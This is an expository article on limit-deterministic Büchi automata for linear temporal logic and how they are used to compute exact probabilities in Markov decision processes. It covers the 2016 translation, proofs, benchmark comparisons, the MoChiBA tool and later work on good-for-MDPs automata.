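# Limit-deterministic Büchi automata for linear temporal logic (Sickert, Esparza, Jaax and Křetínský) and their use in Markov decision processes

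## Checking temporal formulas on Markov decision processes

Probabilistic model checking is a branch of formal verification, which tries to prove that systems meet their specifications. An engineer describes the system as a finite model whose steps depend on chance or on decisions, and writes the requirement as a formula. A program then computes how likely the system is to satisfy the formula. Many requirements concern runs that never end. For example, a server should answer every request for as long as it operates. The usual way to check such requirements is to turn the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads a run step by step, and analyse the system and the automaton together. In *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* (2016), Sickert, Esparza and colleagues introduced a direct translation from formulas to automata that may choose between several moves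 early in a run but not later, and proved that these automata give exact probabilities.

### Systems, policies and formulas

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states. Each state has a set of available actions and a label that lists the basic facts true there. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each next state.

A policy is a rule that picks the actions. It may depend on the whole history of the run, and it may randomise. Verification papers also call it a scheduler, a strategy or an adversary. The choices in an MDP can stand for a controller's decisions but also, as the last name suggests, for an unknown environment or the order in which concurrent processes run. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines the run, and we can ask for the probability that it has some property.

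The tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, contains a small example. From a start state with the label *init*, the action *go* leads to a state with two options. The action *safe* finishes the task with probability 0.3 and returns to the start with probability 0.7. The action *risk* finishes it with probability 0.5 and fails with probability 0.5. A finished system (label *succ*) stays finished, while a failed one can stop permanently or reset to the start. A policy that always picks *safe* eventually finishes the task with probability 1, because the chance of n returns in a row is $0.7^n$, which tends to zero as n grows.

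Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite runs. Treat a run as an infinite word whose letters are the sets of facts true at each step. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has four main operators:

- X φ (next): φ holds from the next step on.
- F φ (eventually): φ holds from some step on, now or later.
- G φ (always): φ holds from every step on.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds from some step on, and φ holds from each step before it.

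The operators can be combined. GF a ("always eventually a") means that a occurs infinitely often, and FG a ("eventually always a") means that a holds forever from some point onwards. The alternating word abab… satisfies GF a but not FG a. The server requirement above is written as G(request → F answer).

Quantitative analysis of an MDP computes the maximal probability of satisfying a formula φ, $\sup_\sigma P^\sigma(\varphi)$, where σ ranges over all policies. The minimal probability is one minus the maximum for the negated formula, so it needs no separate method. Qualitative analysis determines only whether a probability is 0 or 1.

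### The product and its end components

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite word if some run on that word takes accepting transitions infinitely often. It is deterministic if each state has at most one transition for each letter, so that a word has at most one run. Deterministic Büchi automata are less expressive than nondeterministic ones. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG a.

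Rabin automata make up for this with a richer acceptance condition, a list of pairs $(A_i, R_i)$ of sets of transitions. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions from $A_i$ infinitely often and transitions from $R_i$ only finitely often. A single state is then enough for FG a, because we can put the loop for steps with a in A and the loop for steps without a in R.

Given a deterministic automaton for the formula, the standard procedure has four steps.

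1. Build the product, an MDP whose states pair a state of the system with a state of the automaton. Whenever the system moves, the automaton reads the label and moves too.
2. Find the maximal end components of the product. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever while visiting all of it infinitely often. Its actions never lead outside, whatever chance does, and every state in it can reach every other. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it.
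3. Decide which of them are accepting. With a Büchi condition it is enough that the component contains an accepting transition. With a Rabin condition the component must contain an end component that has a transition from some $A_i$ and none from $R_i$.
4. Compute the maximal probability of reaching an accepting component, for instance by linear programming.

Under any policy, a run eventually stays inside an end component with probability 1. It can't settle in a set of states if it keeps returning to a point where a random transition could take it out, because eventually one would. Inside an accepting end component, a policy can take accepting transitions infinitely often with probability 1, so the remaining task is to reach such a component.

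In the example above, the formula X(¬init U succ) requires that, after the first step, the system finishes before it returns to the start. A deterministic automaton can track this with four states: nothing read yet, waiting, satisfied and violated. Of the 16 possible pairs of system and automaton states, eight can occur in the product, and they contain four maximal end components. Only the component that pairs the finished system with "satisfied" is accepting. A policy that plays *safe* reaches it with probability 0.3, because a return to the start violates the formula. A policy that plays *risk* reaches it with probability 0.5, which is the maximum probability of satisfying the formula.

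The amount of computation depends heavily on the automaton. With N system states and m automaton states, the product has up to N·m states. Sickert and colleagues point out that N is typically far larger than m, so a small reduction in m can make the product much smaller. For a system with a million states, using an automaton with five states instead of ten removes up to five million product states.

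### Why free choice gives wrong answers

Model checking without probabilities does not need a deterministic automaton. The model checker can build a non-deterministic Büchi automaton for the negated formula and search its product with the system for a single run that violates the formula. This works because the search will find an accepting run if any sequence of choices leads to one.

In an MDP, the policy has to make the automaton's choices, and it can depend only on the past. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can produce a wrong answer with a small Büchi automaton over the letters a and b. Before each letter, the automaton must guess which one comes next, and a run ends at its first wrong guess. Every infinite word has a run whose guesses match it, so the automaton accepts every word. If a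 fair coin produces the letters, the true probability of acceptance is therefore 1. In the product, however, the policy must make each guess before the toss. The probability of n correct guesses in a row is $2^{-n}$, and the probability of guessing correctly forever is 0, so the procedure returns 0 instead of 1.

Such errors can make the product understate the maximal probability but never overstate it. Any policy on the product gives a policy on the system that does at least as well, because the automaton accepts the word of every successful run. Understating the probability is still a problem when the formula describes a failure and the engineer wants to know how likely an adversary can make it.

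A deterministic automaton has no choices to resolve, so the two probabilities are equal. It therefore became standard to translate the formula into a non-deterministic Büchi automaton and then convert that into a deterministic Rabin automaton, usually with a variant of a construction that Shmuel Safra published in 1988. A formula of length n may need a Büchi automaton with $2^{O(n)}$ states, and Safra's construction turns k states into as many as $2^{O(k \log k)}$, so the whole translation is double exponential. In *Verifying ω-Regular Properties of Markov Chains*, Bustan, Rubin and Vardi criticise the early probabilistic methods for this extra exponential, because those methods needed exponential space while ordinary LTL model checking needs only polynomial space.

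Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) report in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* that about ten years earlier, PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, translated one fairness contract into an automaton with 4 states. A conjunction of two produced over ten thousand states, and the translation of a conjunction of three did not finish within a week. They name the lack of small suitable automata as one of the main reasons why people checked simpler properties on stochastic systems than on hardware.

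### Automata that stop choosing

The problem does not require full determinism. A Büchi automaton is limit-deterministic if its states split into two parts such that all accepting transitions lie in the second part, the second part is deterministic, and no transition leads back out of it. An accepting run can therefore make only finitely many choices. For example, FG a has a limit-deterministic automaton with two states. The first state loops on every letter, and the second has an accepting loop on a alone. The automaton can move from the first state to the second at any time, and the timing of this move is its only choice.

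The idea goes back to Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985). That work and a paper he wrote with Pierre Wolper the next year showed that, for such automata, one can decide in polynomial time whether some policy achieves a positive probability of acceptance. An accepting run makes all its choices within a finite prefix, and there are only countably many finite prefixes. So if the set of accepted words has positive probability, some single way of choosing must accept a subset with positive probability, and a policy can adopt it. This argument does not apply to the next-letter automaton, because it makes infinitely many guesses.

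Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, a 1995 journal article that followed work from 1988, called these automata "deterministic in the limit" and showed how to get one from any Büchi automaton. The new automaton starts by running the old one. Whenever the old automaton is in an accepting state f, the new one may jump into its second part, whose states are pairs (P, Q) of sets. Q contains every state the old automaton could have reached from f so far, and P contains those it could have reached through an accepting state since the current round began. When P equals Q, the new automaton accepts and starts a new round. This is now known as a breakpoint construction, and Safra independently found essentially the same construction. It turns n states into $2^{O(n)}$, against $2^{O(n \log n)}$ for Safra's full determinisation. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis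 also remarked in passing that the first part could be the subset construction of the old automaton, which is deterministic and tracks the set of all states the old automaton might be in.

This was enough for checking a program. To verify that a formula holds with probability 1 under every policy, one builds an automaton for its negation and checks that no policy satisfies the negation with positive probability. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that this problem is complete for double exponential time, so a better translation could not remove the worst case and could only keep the automata small for formulas that people write in practice.

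But they also stated that their conversion does not help to compute the exact probability, or even to test directly whether it is 1. For example, suppose an automaton must jump, before it reads anything, into one of two deterministic parts, one accepting the words that begin with a and the other the words that begin with b. This automaton is limit-deterministic and accepts every word over {a, b}. But if a fair coin toss determines the first letter, a policy that has to jump before the toss succeeds only half the time, so the product gives 1/2 although the true probability is 1.

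*Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (Hahn, Li and colleagues, 2013; presented at CONCUR 2015) obtains exact probabilities without Safra's construction by using several automata. The algorithm first forms the product of the system with a subset construction and tests each component against two acceptance conditions, one too strict and one too generous. If both tests give the same result, the component is decided. Otherwise, the algorithm builds a breakpoint automaton for that component alone. If the component is still undecided, the algorithm tries breakpoint automata from several starting states or uses a Rabin automaton for just that part of the model. For a Büchi automaton with n states and k accepting sets, the complexity of the automata constructions falls from $n^{O(k \cdot n)}$ to $O(k \cdot 3^n)$. The prototype outperformed the Rabin-based approach on most of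 the properties tested. It did worse on some because a single Rabin automaton can decide a component on which the breakpoint method needs several rounds.

In 2016, researchers had limit-deterministic automata and could compute exact probabilities, but they had no explicit way to use one such automaton with the standard four steps unchanged, as existing tools would require. They also had no direct translation from full LTL, so they had to build a non-deterministic Büchi automaton first and convert it, and the resulting sets of states obscured the structure of the formula. Kini and Viswanathan's 2015 translation had only a single exponential blow-up, but it covered only formulas in which no U appears inside a G. Unambiguous Büchi automata, which have at most one accepting run for each word, worked for systems without decisions but not for MDPs.

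The four people who filled the gap, Salomon Sickert (the first author), Javier Esparza, Stefan Jaax and Jan Křetínský, were all at the Technical University of Munich. Esparza and Křetínský had already been trying to avoid determinisation. Their *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) translates formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G directly into deterministic automata, and *From LTL to Deterministic Automata* (2014) extends this approach to all of LTL. Křetínský and several co-authors developed a series of tools named Rabinizer from this work. The 2016 translation builds on the one from 2014 but produces limit-deterministic automata instead of Rabin automata, which, according to Sickert and colleagues, makes the construction much simpler.

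## From a formula to an automaton that guesses once

### What is left to satisfy

If a word has to satisfy F b and its first letter does not contain b, the rest of the word still has to satisfy F b. If the first letter does contain b, there is nothing left to check. The 2016 translation does this bookkeeping for every formula with a function from the 2014 translation, af (read "after"). For a formula φ and a letter ν, af(φ, ν) is the formula that the rest of the word must satisfy:

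- af(a, ν) is true if ν contains a, and false otherwise.
- af(X φ, ν) = φ
- af(F φ, ν) = af(φ, ν) ∨ F φ
- af(G φ, ν) = af(φ, ν) ∧ G φ
- af(φ U ψ, ν) = af(ψ, ν) ∨ (af(φ, ν) ∧ φ U ψ)

af works separately on each side of an "and" or "or". "Not" appears only directly in front of basic facts, because the translation first pushes all negations inwards. For example, applying af to a ∨ (b U c) gives true for the letters {a} and {c}, b U c for {b}, and false for the empty letter ∅. To read a finite word, we apply af to each letter in turn. For every finite word w and infinite word w′, the word ww′ satisfies φ exactly when w′ satisfies af(φ, w).

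Repeated rewriting makes formulas longer and longer, so the translation treats two formulas as the same if they are equivalent in propositional logic when each temporal subformula is read as a variable. For instance, F b ∧ (a ∨ F b) counts as F b. Since af only recombines subformulas of the original formula, a formula with n subformulas can lead to at most $2^{2^n}$ different formulas, one for each Boolean function of n variables.

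### The initial component and the jump

The states of the initial component are the formulas that af can produce from φ, and a letter ν leads from φ′ to af(φ′, ν). This component is deterministic and has no accepting transitions.

Sickert and colleagues illustrate the construction with the formula c ∨ XG ψ, where ψ is a ∨ F b. The initial component has four states: the formula itself, G ψ, G ψ ∧ F b, and true. The first letter leads to true if it contains c and to G ψ otherwise. From G ψ, a letter with neither a nor b leads to G ψ ∧ F b, and the next letter with b leads back to G ψ.

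For formulas without G this would almost be enough, because if a word satisfies such a formula, af gives true after finitely many letters. For a formula like G a, af never gives true, because the remaining formula is still G a however many letters containing a the automaton reads.

So at any point the automaton may jump. It picks a set 𝒢 of G-subformulas and guesses that all of them hold from now on. Let φ′[𝒢] be the current formula φ′ with true in place of every G-subformula in 𝒢 and false in place of every other one. The accepting component then has to check that

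- φ′[𝒢] holds, and
- G(ψ[𝒢]) holds for every G ψ in 𝒢.

Neither check involves nested G operators. For G(a ∨ G b), guessing only the outer formula leaves G a to check, and guessing both leaves G b. Replacing the formulas outside 𝒢 with false is safe because they are never negated, so the replacement can only make φ′ harder to satisfy.

The worked example has two possible guesses. If 𝒢 contains G ψ, the initial formula becomes c ∨ X true, which is always true, so only G ψ is left to check. If 𝒢 is empty, the formula becomes c ∨ X false, so the first letter after the jump must contain c.

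The timing of the jump matters too. A word whose first letter is empty and whose later letters are all {a} satisfies the formula, but an immediate jump fails with either guess, because c is missing and a ∨ F b is false at the first step, since b never occurs. The automaton has to read one letter, reach G ψ, and jump from there.

### Checking that something holds forever

To verify G ψ for a formula ψ without G, the automaton must check ψ anew at every step. It cannot just collect all these obligations in one conjunction, because the conjunction may never become true even when G ψ holds. For example, if the formula is GX a and a always holds, each obligation "a at the next step" is met one step later, but by then there is a new one.

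The G-monitor, a small deterministic Büchi automaton, gets around this with a pair (ξ, ζ). The formula ξ is the current obligation and ζ is the obligation on hold. The monitor starts in (ψ, true). On a letter ν it moves as follows:

- If af(ξ, ν) is true, the current obligation is complete. The monitor moves to (af(ζ, ν) ∧ ψ, true), and this transition is accepting.
- Otherwise it moves to (af(ξ, ν), af(ζ, ν) ∧ ψ).

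The automaton thus sets new copies of ψ aside until the current obligation is finished. If it finishes obligations infinitely often, it eventually checks every copy. This is the breakpoint construction again, with formulas in place of sets of states.

For ψ = a ∨ F b, the letters ∅, ∅, {b} have this effect:

| Letter | Current obligation | On hold | Accepting transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | ψ | true | |
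| ∅ | F b | ψ | no |
| ∅ | F b | F b | no |
| {b} | ψ | true | yes |

After the first empty letter, ψ has become F b and a fresh copy of ψ goes on hold. After the second, the formula on hold is F b ∧ ψ, which the monitor treats as F b. The letter {b} then completes the current obligation and also satisfies the F b on hold, so only the newest copy of ψ remains. The monitor has only these three states. One optimisation in the 2016 paper reduces them further by replacing ζ with true whenever ξ implies ζ, which here merges the last two states into (F b, true).

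The accepting component has a separate block for each set 𝒢. A block runs one G-monitor for each formula in 𝒢 and an auxiliary monitor that applies af to φ′[𝒢] until the formula becomes true. A run is accepting if the auxiliary monitor reaches true and every G-monitor takes accepting transitions infinitely often. This is a generalised Büchi condition, with one set of accepting transitions for each G-subformula.

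In the example, the block for {G ψ} has six states because it combines a three-state G-monitor with a two-state auxiliary monitor for F b. The block for the empty set has two states. With the four initial states, the automaton has twelve states, not counting dead ends from which it can never accept.

### Why it accepts the right words

Suppose a word satisfies φ. Let 𝒢 be the set of G-subformulas of φ that become true at some point of the word. This set is finite, and its formulas stay true once they become true, so from some step on all of them hold. The automaton can wait until then and jump with 𝒢. From that step, the G-subformulas in 𝒢 always hold and the others never do, so replacing them with true and false respectively does not affect whether the remaining formula φ′ holds. The resulting formula φ′[𝒢] therefore holds and contains no G, so the auxiliary monitor reaches true. The G-monitors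 accept for the same reason.

Conversely, suppose an accepting run jumps with some set 𝒢. The G-monitors guarantee G(ψ[𝒢]) for each G ψ in 𝒢. An innermost G-formula contains no other G, so its monitor checks it unchanged. By induction on nesting depth, every formula in 𝒢 then holds. The automaton may have replaced a true G-formula with false, but this only makes the formulas it checks harder to satisfy. So φ′ holds after the jump, and by the main property of af the whole word satisfies φ.

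A wrong guess can therefore make a run fail, but it can never make the automaton accept a wrong word.

### How large the automata get

For a formula of length n, a block tracks at most 2n + 1 formulas, two for each G-monitor and one for the auxiliary monitor. Each can take at most $2^{2^n}$ values, and there are at most $2^n$ blocks, so the automaton has at most $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states. At the time, the best known bound for the 2014 translation to Rabin automata was triple exponential.

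No translation to limit-deterministic automata can avoid the double exponential blowup. Sickert and colleagues give formulas of size O(n²) for which every such automaton needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states. These formulas describe an endless series of blocks. Each block lists some binary words of length n and ends with a marker, followed by one of the listed words. At the marker, the state of a deterministic automaton has to record which words the block contained, and there are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets. A general nondeterministic automaton could guess the final word of each block in advance. A limit-deterministic automaton can do so for only finitely many blocks, and its deterministic accepting component has to process all the others.

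Sickert and colleagues compared their program ltl2ldba with four other tools on practical formulas, giving each tool 4 GB of memory and five minutes per formula. LTL3BA and Spot produced Büchi automata, and where necessary a second step made these limit-deterministic by the method of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis. ltl2dstar produced Rabin automata using Safra's construction, and Rabinizer 3.1 produced them directly. The table gives the number of states for some of the formulas, with the number of acceptance sets in parentheses.

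| Formula | LTL3BA | Spot | ltl2ldba | ltl2dstar | Rabinizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, k = 2 | 40 (1) | 62 (1) | 5 (2) | 4,385 (14) | 13 (8) |
| Fairness, k = 3 | 326 (1) | 571 (1) | 9 (3) | failed | 198 (16) |
| GF(F a ∨ GX b ∨ FG(a ∨ XX b)) | 35 (1) | 14 (1) | 19 (3) | 7 (6) | 13 (6) |
| f(0,4) | 18 (1) | 18 (1) | 16 (1) | 12 (4) | 9 (4) |
| f(2,4) | 12,314 (1) | 14,161 (1) | 92 (4) | failed | 139 (8) |
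| Total for 359 formulas | 55,444 (353) | 29,559 (356) | 9,518 (889) | 382,350 (1,670) | 10,616 (2,554) |
| Failures among the 359 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The fairness formulas are conjunctions of k constraints of the form GF a ∨ FG b. The family f nests GF and U more deeply as its first parameter grows. For example, f(0,4) is (GF a) U (XXXX b), while f(2,4) adds two layers around a formula of this kind. The new translation did best on the fairness formulas and the deeply nested ones. It did worse than both Rabin tools on f(0,4), and on the third formula in the table it did better than only LTL3BA. Over the 359 formulas from earlier collections, its total was about 10 percent below Rabinizer's, and it used roughly a third as many acceptance sets.

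These totals are only a rough guide. Each tool's total leaves out the formulas it failed on, which puts Spot at a disadvantage because it finished them all. The Büchi tools also had to use state-based acceptance with a single acceptance set, which tends to increase the number of states. On the other hand, ltl2ldba ran without post-processing.

State counts can also mislead when the acceptance conditions differ. *MoChiBA*, Sickert and Křetínský's paper on their model checker of that name, starts from a ∧ X(FG a ∨ FG b), for which Spot's Rabin automaton and their LDBA each have four states. When FG c and FG d are added as disjuncts, the Rabin automaton grows to 26 states and the LDBA to six, one more for each new guess. But a smaller Rabin automaton is possible, because a disjunction of FG-formulas needs only one state if acceptance is on transitions and each disjunct has its own Rabin pair.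 In later tests by the same group, the direct Rabin translations produced a one-state automaton with ten acceptance sets for five such disjuncts, while the LDBA had six states. The LDBA's simple acceptance condition is a more dependable advantage than its size.

### Translations since 2016

One question left open in the 2016 paper was whether its construction could match the single exponential size that Kini and Viswanathan had reached in 2015 for formulas with no U inside a G. In *Optimal Translation of LTL to Limit Deterministic Automata* (2017), Kini and Viswanathan point out that the 2016 construction can produce double exponential automata even for formulas built only from "and", "or" and F. Their 2017 translation covers all of LTL and stays single exponential on a larger fragment than the one from 2015. The larger fragment includes, for example, G(p ∨ (q U r)), which no formula of the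 older fragment can express.

Kini and Viswanathan achieve the single exponential bound with more guessing. For each G-subformula, the automaton predicts whether it already holds, will hold later or will never hold, and it makes similar predictions for F-subformulas. When a U or an "or" stands outside every G, the automaton also chooses at each step how to satisfy it, instead of tracking both possibilities in its state. An accepting run still makes finitely many choices, but they are no longer confined to one jump. Kini and Viswanathan apply their automata to qualitative analysis and name quantitative analysis as an advantage of the 2016 translation. Their result shows that the single exponential bound is possible for limit-deterministic automata, but they did not get it by adapting the 2016 construction, which is what the original question had asked about.

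Another open question was how to support the release operator R, the dual of U, directly. The 2016 translation has to express R through U and G, which can lengthen formulas. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) settled this with a translation that handles R and related operators directly. An extended version appeared in the Journal of the ACM in 2020.

It also treats F and G symmetrically, so the automaton guesses both which G-formulas eventually hold forever and which F- and U-formulas hold infinitely often. Consider G(a ∨ F b) again. If the guess is that F b holds infinitely often, the formula becomes trivial and only GF b is left to check. If the guess is that F b no longer holds, only G a is left. A deterministic automaton can easily check either one, so the monitor with its obligation on hold is no longer needed. Checking one guess may assume another,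 but only one about a smaller subformula, so the argument is not circular. From the same theorem, Esparza and colleagues derive deterministic Rabin automata and limit-deterministic automata of double exponential size, and non-deterministic Büchi automata of single exponential size.

The 2016 paper also raised the question of whether its approach could help with synthesis, the task of constructing a system that satisfies a formula whatever its environment does. Limit-determinism is not enough for synthesis, which usually relies on a deterministic parity automaton. Each transition of such an automaton has a number, called its colour, and a run is accepting if the smallest colour that occurs infinitely often is even. *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of a 2017 conference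 paper, shows how to construct a deterministic parity automaton from an LDBA.

The parity automaton follows all possible jumps at once. It keeps a list of the runs in the accepting component, oldest first. If two runs reach the same state, it drops the later one. When the run in position i takes an accepting transition, the automaton emits the colour 2i. When that run dies or merges with an earlier one, it emits 2i − 1, which cancels the run's earlier accepting transitions. If several such events coincide, the automaton emits the smallest colour. A run that takes infinitely many accepting transitions eventually settles in some position, and from then on its even colour recurs without a smaller odd one to cancel it.

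In general this turns n states into $2^{O(n \log n)}$, and no translation can do fundamentally better. Applied to an LDBA of double exponential size, it would produce an automaton of triple exponential size. The formulas attached to the LDBA's states can prevent this by showing when earlier runs in the list already cover everything a later run could accept, so that the automaton can drop the later run. With this pruning, the whole translation from LTL is double exponential, as it is with Safra-style constructions. Strix, a synthesis tool that uses the translation, won the LTL track of the annual synthesis competition in 2018 and 2019.

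The 2022 paper also compares the 2016 translation to LDBAs with the newer, unified one. On a standard collection of specification patterns and their negations, the automata had a geometric mean of 6.16 states with the 2016 translation and 5.68 with the unified one. On a second set, of parametrised formulas, the means were 7.47 and 7.94. The sizes differed much more on individual formulas. For one pattern, the final parity automaton had 15 states via the 2016 translation and 838 via the unified one, and for the pattern's negation the numbers were 74 and 23. The direct translations to Rabin automata had lower means than either on both sets, between 4.75 and 5.51 states. Neither LDBA translation always gives the smaller automaton, so a program can run both and keep the smaller result.

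The group's translators, including ltl2ldba, are now part of Owl, a library for automata and LTL by Křetínský, Tobias Meggendorfer and Sickert. Andriushchenko and colleagues' survey of the field lists Owl, Rabinizer and Spot among the tools that now match the scalability of translators to non-deterministic automata. PRISM can import automata from such external translators through a common file format.

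Two of the 2016 questions were practical. The effect of post-processing on the size of the automata is still unclear, because the later tests combine it with other improvements. MoChiBA examined the effect on the speed of quantitative model checking.

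## Why one guess is enough for exact probabilities

### Guessing too early

Limit-determinism restricts how often an automaton can choose, but not when it must choose. The automaton that must guess the first letter before reading it therefore gives a probability of 1/2 for a fair coin instead of 1, although it guesses only once.

The size of the error depends on the system. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) describes an automaton that accepts only the words aaa… and abbb… and must choose between them while reading the first a. On a system that produces one of these words with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, the product gives a probability of 2/3 instead of 1.

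Both results are wrong, but they are positive. With any LDBA, the product gives a positive probability whenever the true maximal probability is positive, because all the choices in an accepting run occur within a finite prefix.

Applying this test to the negated formula also determines whether the original formula holds with probability 1 under every policy. In the coin example, no word satisfies the negation, so the test correctly returns yes. However, the test can't distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

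### Jumps as actions

The only choices in the 2016 automaton are the jumps, and Sickert and colleagues turn each jump into an extra action of the product. A product state (s, p) consists of a system state s and an automaton state p.

- An ordinary action α leads to (s′, p′) with the probability that α leads from s to s′ in the system. Here p′ is the state that the automaton reaches from p by reading the label of s′.
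- If the automaton can jump from p to q, the action ε_q leads to (s, q) with probability 1. The system does not move and the automaton reads no letter.

The rest of the standard procedure stays the same. A maximal end component is accepting if it contains at least one transition from each acceptance set. Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper states that, for the automaton A of any formula φ and for any MDP M,

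$$\sup_\sigma P^{M_\sigma}(\varphi) = \sup_{\sigma'} P^{(M \times A)_{\sigma'}}(\text{reach an accepting component}),$$

where σ ranges over the policies of M and σ′ over those of the product.

An example is the formula FG a ∨ FG b on a system whose start state offers two actions. Each action leads at random to a state where a always holds, one where b always holds, or one where neither ever holds, and the system then stays there. The automaton has an initial state that loops on every letter, and it can jump from there to a state that checks G a or to one that checks G b. The last two columns of the table give the highest probability of success when the policy jumps after the random draw and when it has to jump before the draw.

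| | a forever | b forever | neither | jump after | jump before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Action 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A policy can take action 1 and jump to the matching check once the system has reached its next state. It succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, which is the true maximum. An automaton that forced the jump before the draw would give 3/4. It would also lead to the wrong action, because action 2 is best for a policy that must choose a or b in advance.

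### Why waiting and jumping lose nothing

The maximal probability in the product is never higher than the true one, whatever the automaton. The proof therefore only has to show that for every policy σ on the system, some policy on the product does at least as well. It can consider only finite-memory policies, because one of them is always optimal. This follows from the product with a deterministic parity automaton, where some optimal policy depends only on the current product state.

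Once we fix such a policy σ, the system and the policy's memory together form a finite Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. With probability 1 the chain reaches a bottom component, a set of states that it cannot leave and in which it visits every state infinitely often. In the example, the bottom components are the three states where the system can end up.

In a bottom component, every G-subformula G ψ holds either with probability 1 from every state or with probability 0 from every state. Suppose that from some state c there is a positive probability that ψ fails at some later step. The chain keeps returning to c, and each return brings the same chance of another failure, so ψ fails infinitely often with probability 1, and G ψ never becomes true. If there is no such state c, G ψ holds with probability 1 from every state in the component.

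The policy on the product copies σ and keeps the automaton in its initial component until the chain enters a bottom component. It then makes the automaton jump with the set 𝒢 of G-subformulas that hold there, and continues copying σ. Sickert and colleagues have to rule out two ways this could lose probability.

A run that waits before jumping can still accept any word that an earlier jump would have accepted. Suppose the automaton has read a finite word w, and a run that jumped earlier would accept the remaining word w′. Then ww′ satisfies φ, because the automaton accepts only words that satisfy φ. By the main property of af, w′ satisfies af(φ, w), which labels the current state of the initial component. So a run that has waited in this component can still accept w′. The automaton that has to guess on the first letter has no such state to wait in.

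With probability 1, the jump does not make the accepting component reject a run on which the formula still holds. From the bottom component onwards, each formula in 𝒢 almost surely holds at every step, and every other G-subformula holds at none. Replacing them with true and false therefore does not affect whether the current formula holds, and the monitors accept with the same probability as before the jump. So the policy on the product succeeds with the same probability as σ. Its accepting runs settle in accepting end components with probability 1, which proves the theorem.

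The argument also covers some older automata. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis had mentioned in passing that the first part of their LDBAs could be the deterministic subset construction, and Sickert and colleagues remark that this version qualifies. The guess may have to come a little later, once the system and the tracked set of states have settled together. The lazy method that Hahn and colleagues presented at CONCUR 2015 uses essentially the same automata in a more complex algorithm. A suitable automaton had therefore existed for decades. The 2016 paper contributed an explicit proof that one such automaton works in the unchanged standard procedure, and a way to build it directly from the formula.

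### MoChiBA and current model checkers

Sickert and Křetínský implemented the method in MoChiBA (2016), an extension of PRISM that replaces PRISM's LTL model checker and end-component computation.

Because the proof shows that waiting loses nothing, the program creates jump actions only in states that belong to an end component of the system combined with the initial component. In the example above, it would create none in the start state. This keeps the product small, because every jump adds another copy of part of the system.

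The second comes from the acceptance condition. A Rabin pair requires that some transitions occur only finitely often, so a model checker has to remove them and compute the end components again for each pair. With a generalised Büchi condition, MoChiBA computes the end components once and checks whether each one contains a transition from every acceptance set. It also handles the parts of the product reached by different jumps separately, since no transition connects them.

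Sickert and Křetínský tested 16 properties on the Pnueli-Zuck protocol, a randomised algorithm that keeps processes from using a shared resource at the same time. They compared MoChiBA with PRISM, run with either its built-in translation or Rabinizer, and with two configurations of IscasMC, the tool that implements the lazy method. Each run had a limit of one hour and 12 GB of memory. The table shows some run times in seconds for five processes. In the formulas, aᵢ means process i is in state 10, and bᵢ means it is in state 0.

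| Property | MoChiBA | PRISM, built-in | PRISM with Rabinizer | IscasMC, breakpoint | IscasMC, Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: max, GF a₁ ∧ GF a₂ ∧ GF a₃ | 2 | 230 | < 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 3: min, GF a₁ ∧ GF a₂ ∧ GF a₃ ∧ GF a₄ | 11 | failed | 572 | 18 | 641 |
| 5: max, (GF b₁ ∨ FG ¬b₁) ∧ (GF b₂ ∨ FG ¬b₂) | 1 | < 1 | 403 | 17 | 59 |
| 9: max, three G-formulas and two fairness conditions | 99 | failed | failed | 125 | failed |
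| 12: max, (GF a₁) U (XXXX a₂) | 5 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2,381 |
| 16: max, XXXXXX b₁ | 3 | < 1 | < 1 | 19 | 16 |

Property 3 suits the method well. Computing its minimum probability requires the negated formula, which is a disjunction of four FG-formulas like the one in the worked example. Property 16 concerns only the first seven steps, so there is nothing to guess, and the older methods were faster. Property 5 is true of every run. PRISM's built-in translation handled it in under a second, while Rabinizer's took almost seven minutes.

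With five processes, MoChiBA was the fastest on nine of the 16 properties and tied on one. On the other six it was slower by about three seconds at most. This answers the question about speed that the 2016 paper left open, but only for one protocol. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the automata from that of the program around them, because MoChiBA stores every state of the product explicitly, whereas PRISM ran with its symbolic engine, its fastest option on these problems.

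The main model checkers did not switch to limit-deterministic automata. According to the tool survey by Andriushchenko and colleagues, PRISM still uses deterministic automata, usually with a Rabin or generalised Rabin condition. Storm takes deterministic automata with arbitrary Boolean acceptance conditions from Spot. EPMC, the successor of IscasMC, uses the lazy method, and MultiGain 2.0 extends PRISM to combine LTL with long-run average rewards. More recently, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) asserted in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* that all state-of-the-art systems implement translations to automata with restricted choices. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's account of PRISM and Storm, unless deterministic automata count as a special case.

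### Good for MDPs

The 2016 proof shows that certain LDBAs are suitable, but an automaton need not be limit-deterministic to be suitable. Hahn and colleagues defined the whole class of suitable automata in their 2019 paper. An automaton is good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the maximal probability of an accepting run in the product equals the maximal probability that the MDP produces a word in the automaton's language. Deterministic automata and the LDBAs from the usual constructions have this property, but the automaton that guesses every next letter does not.

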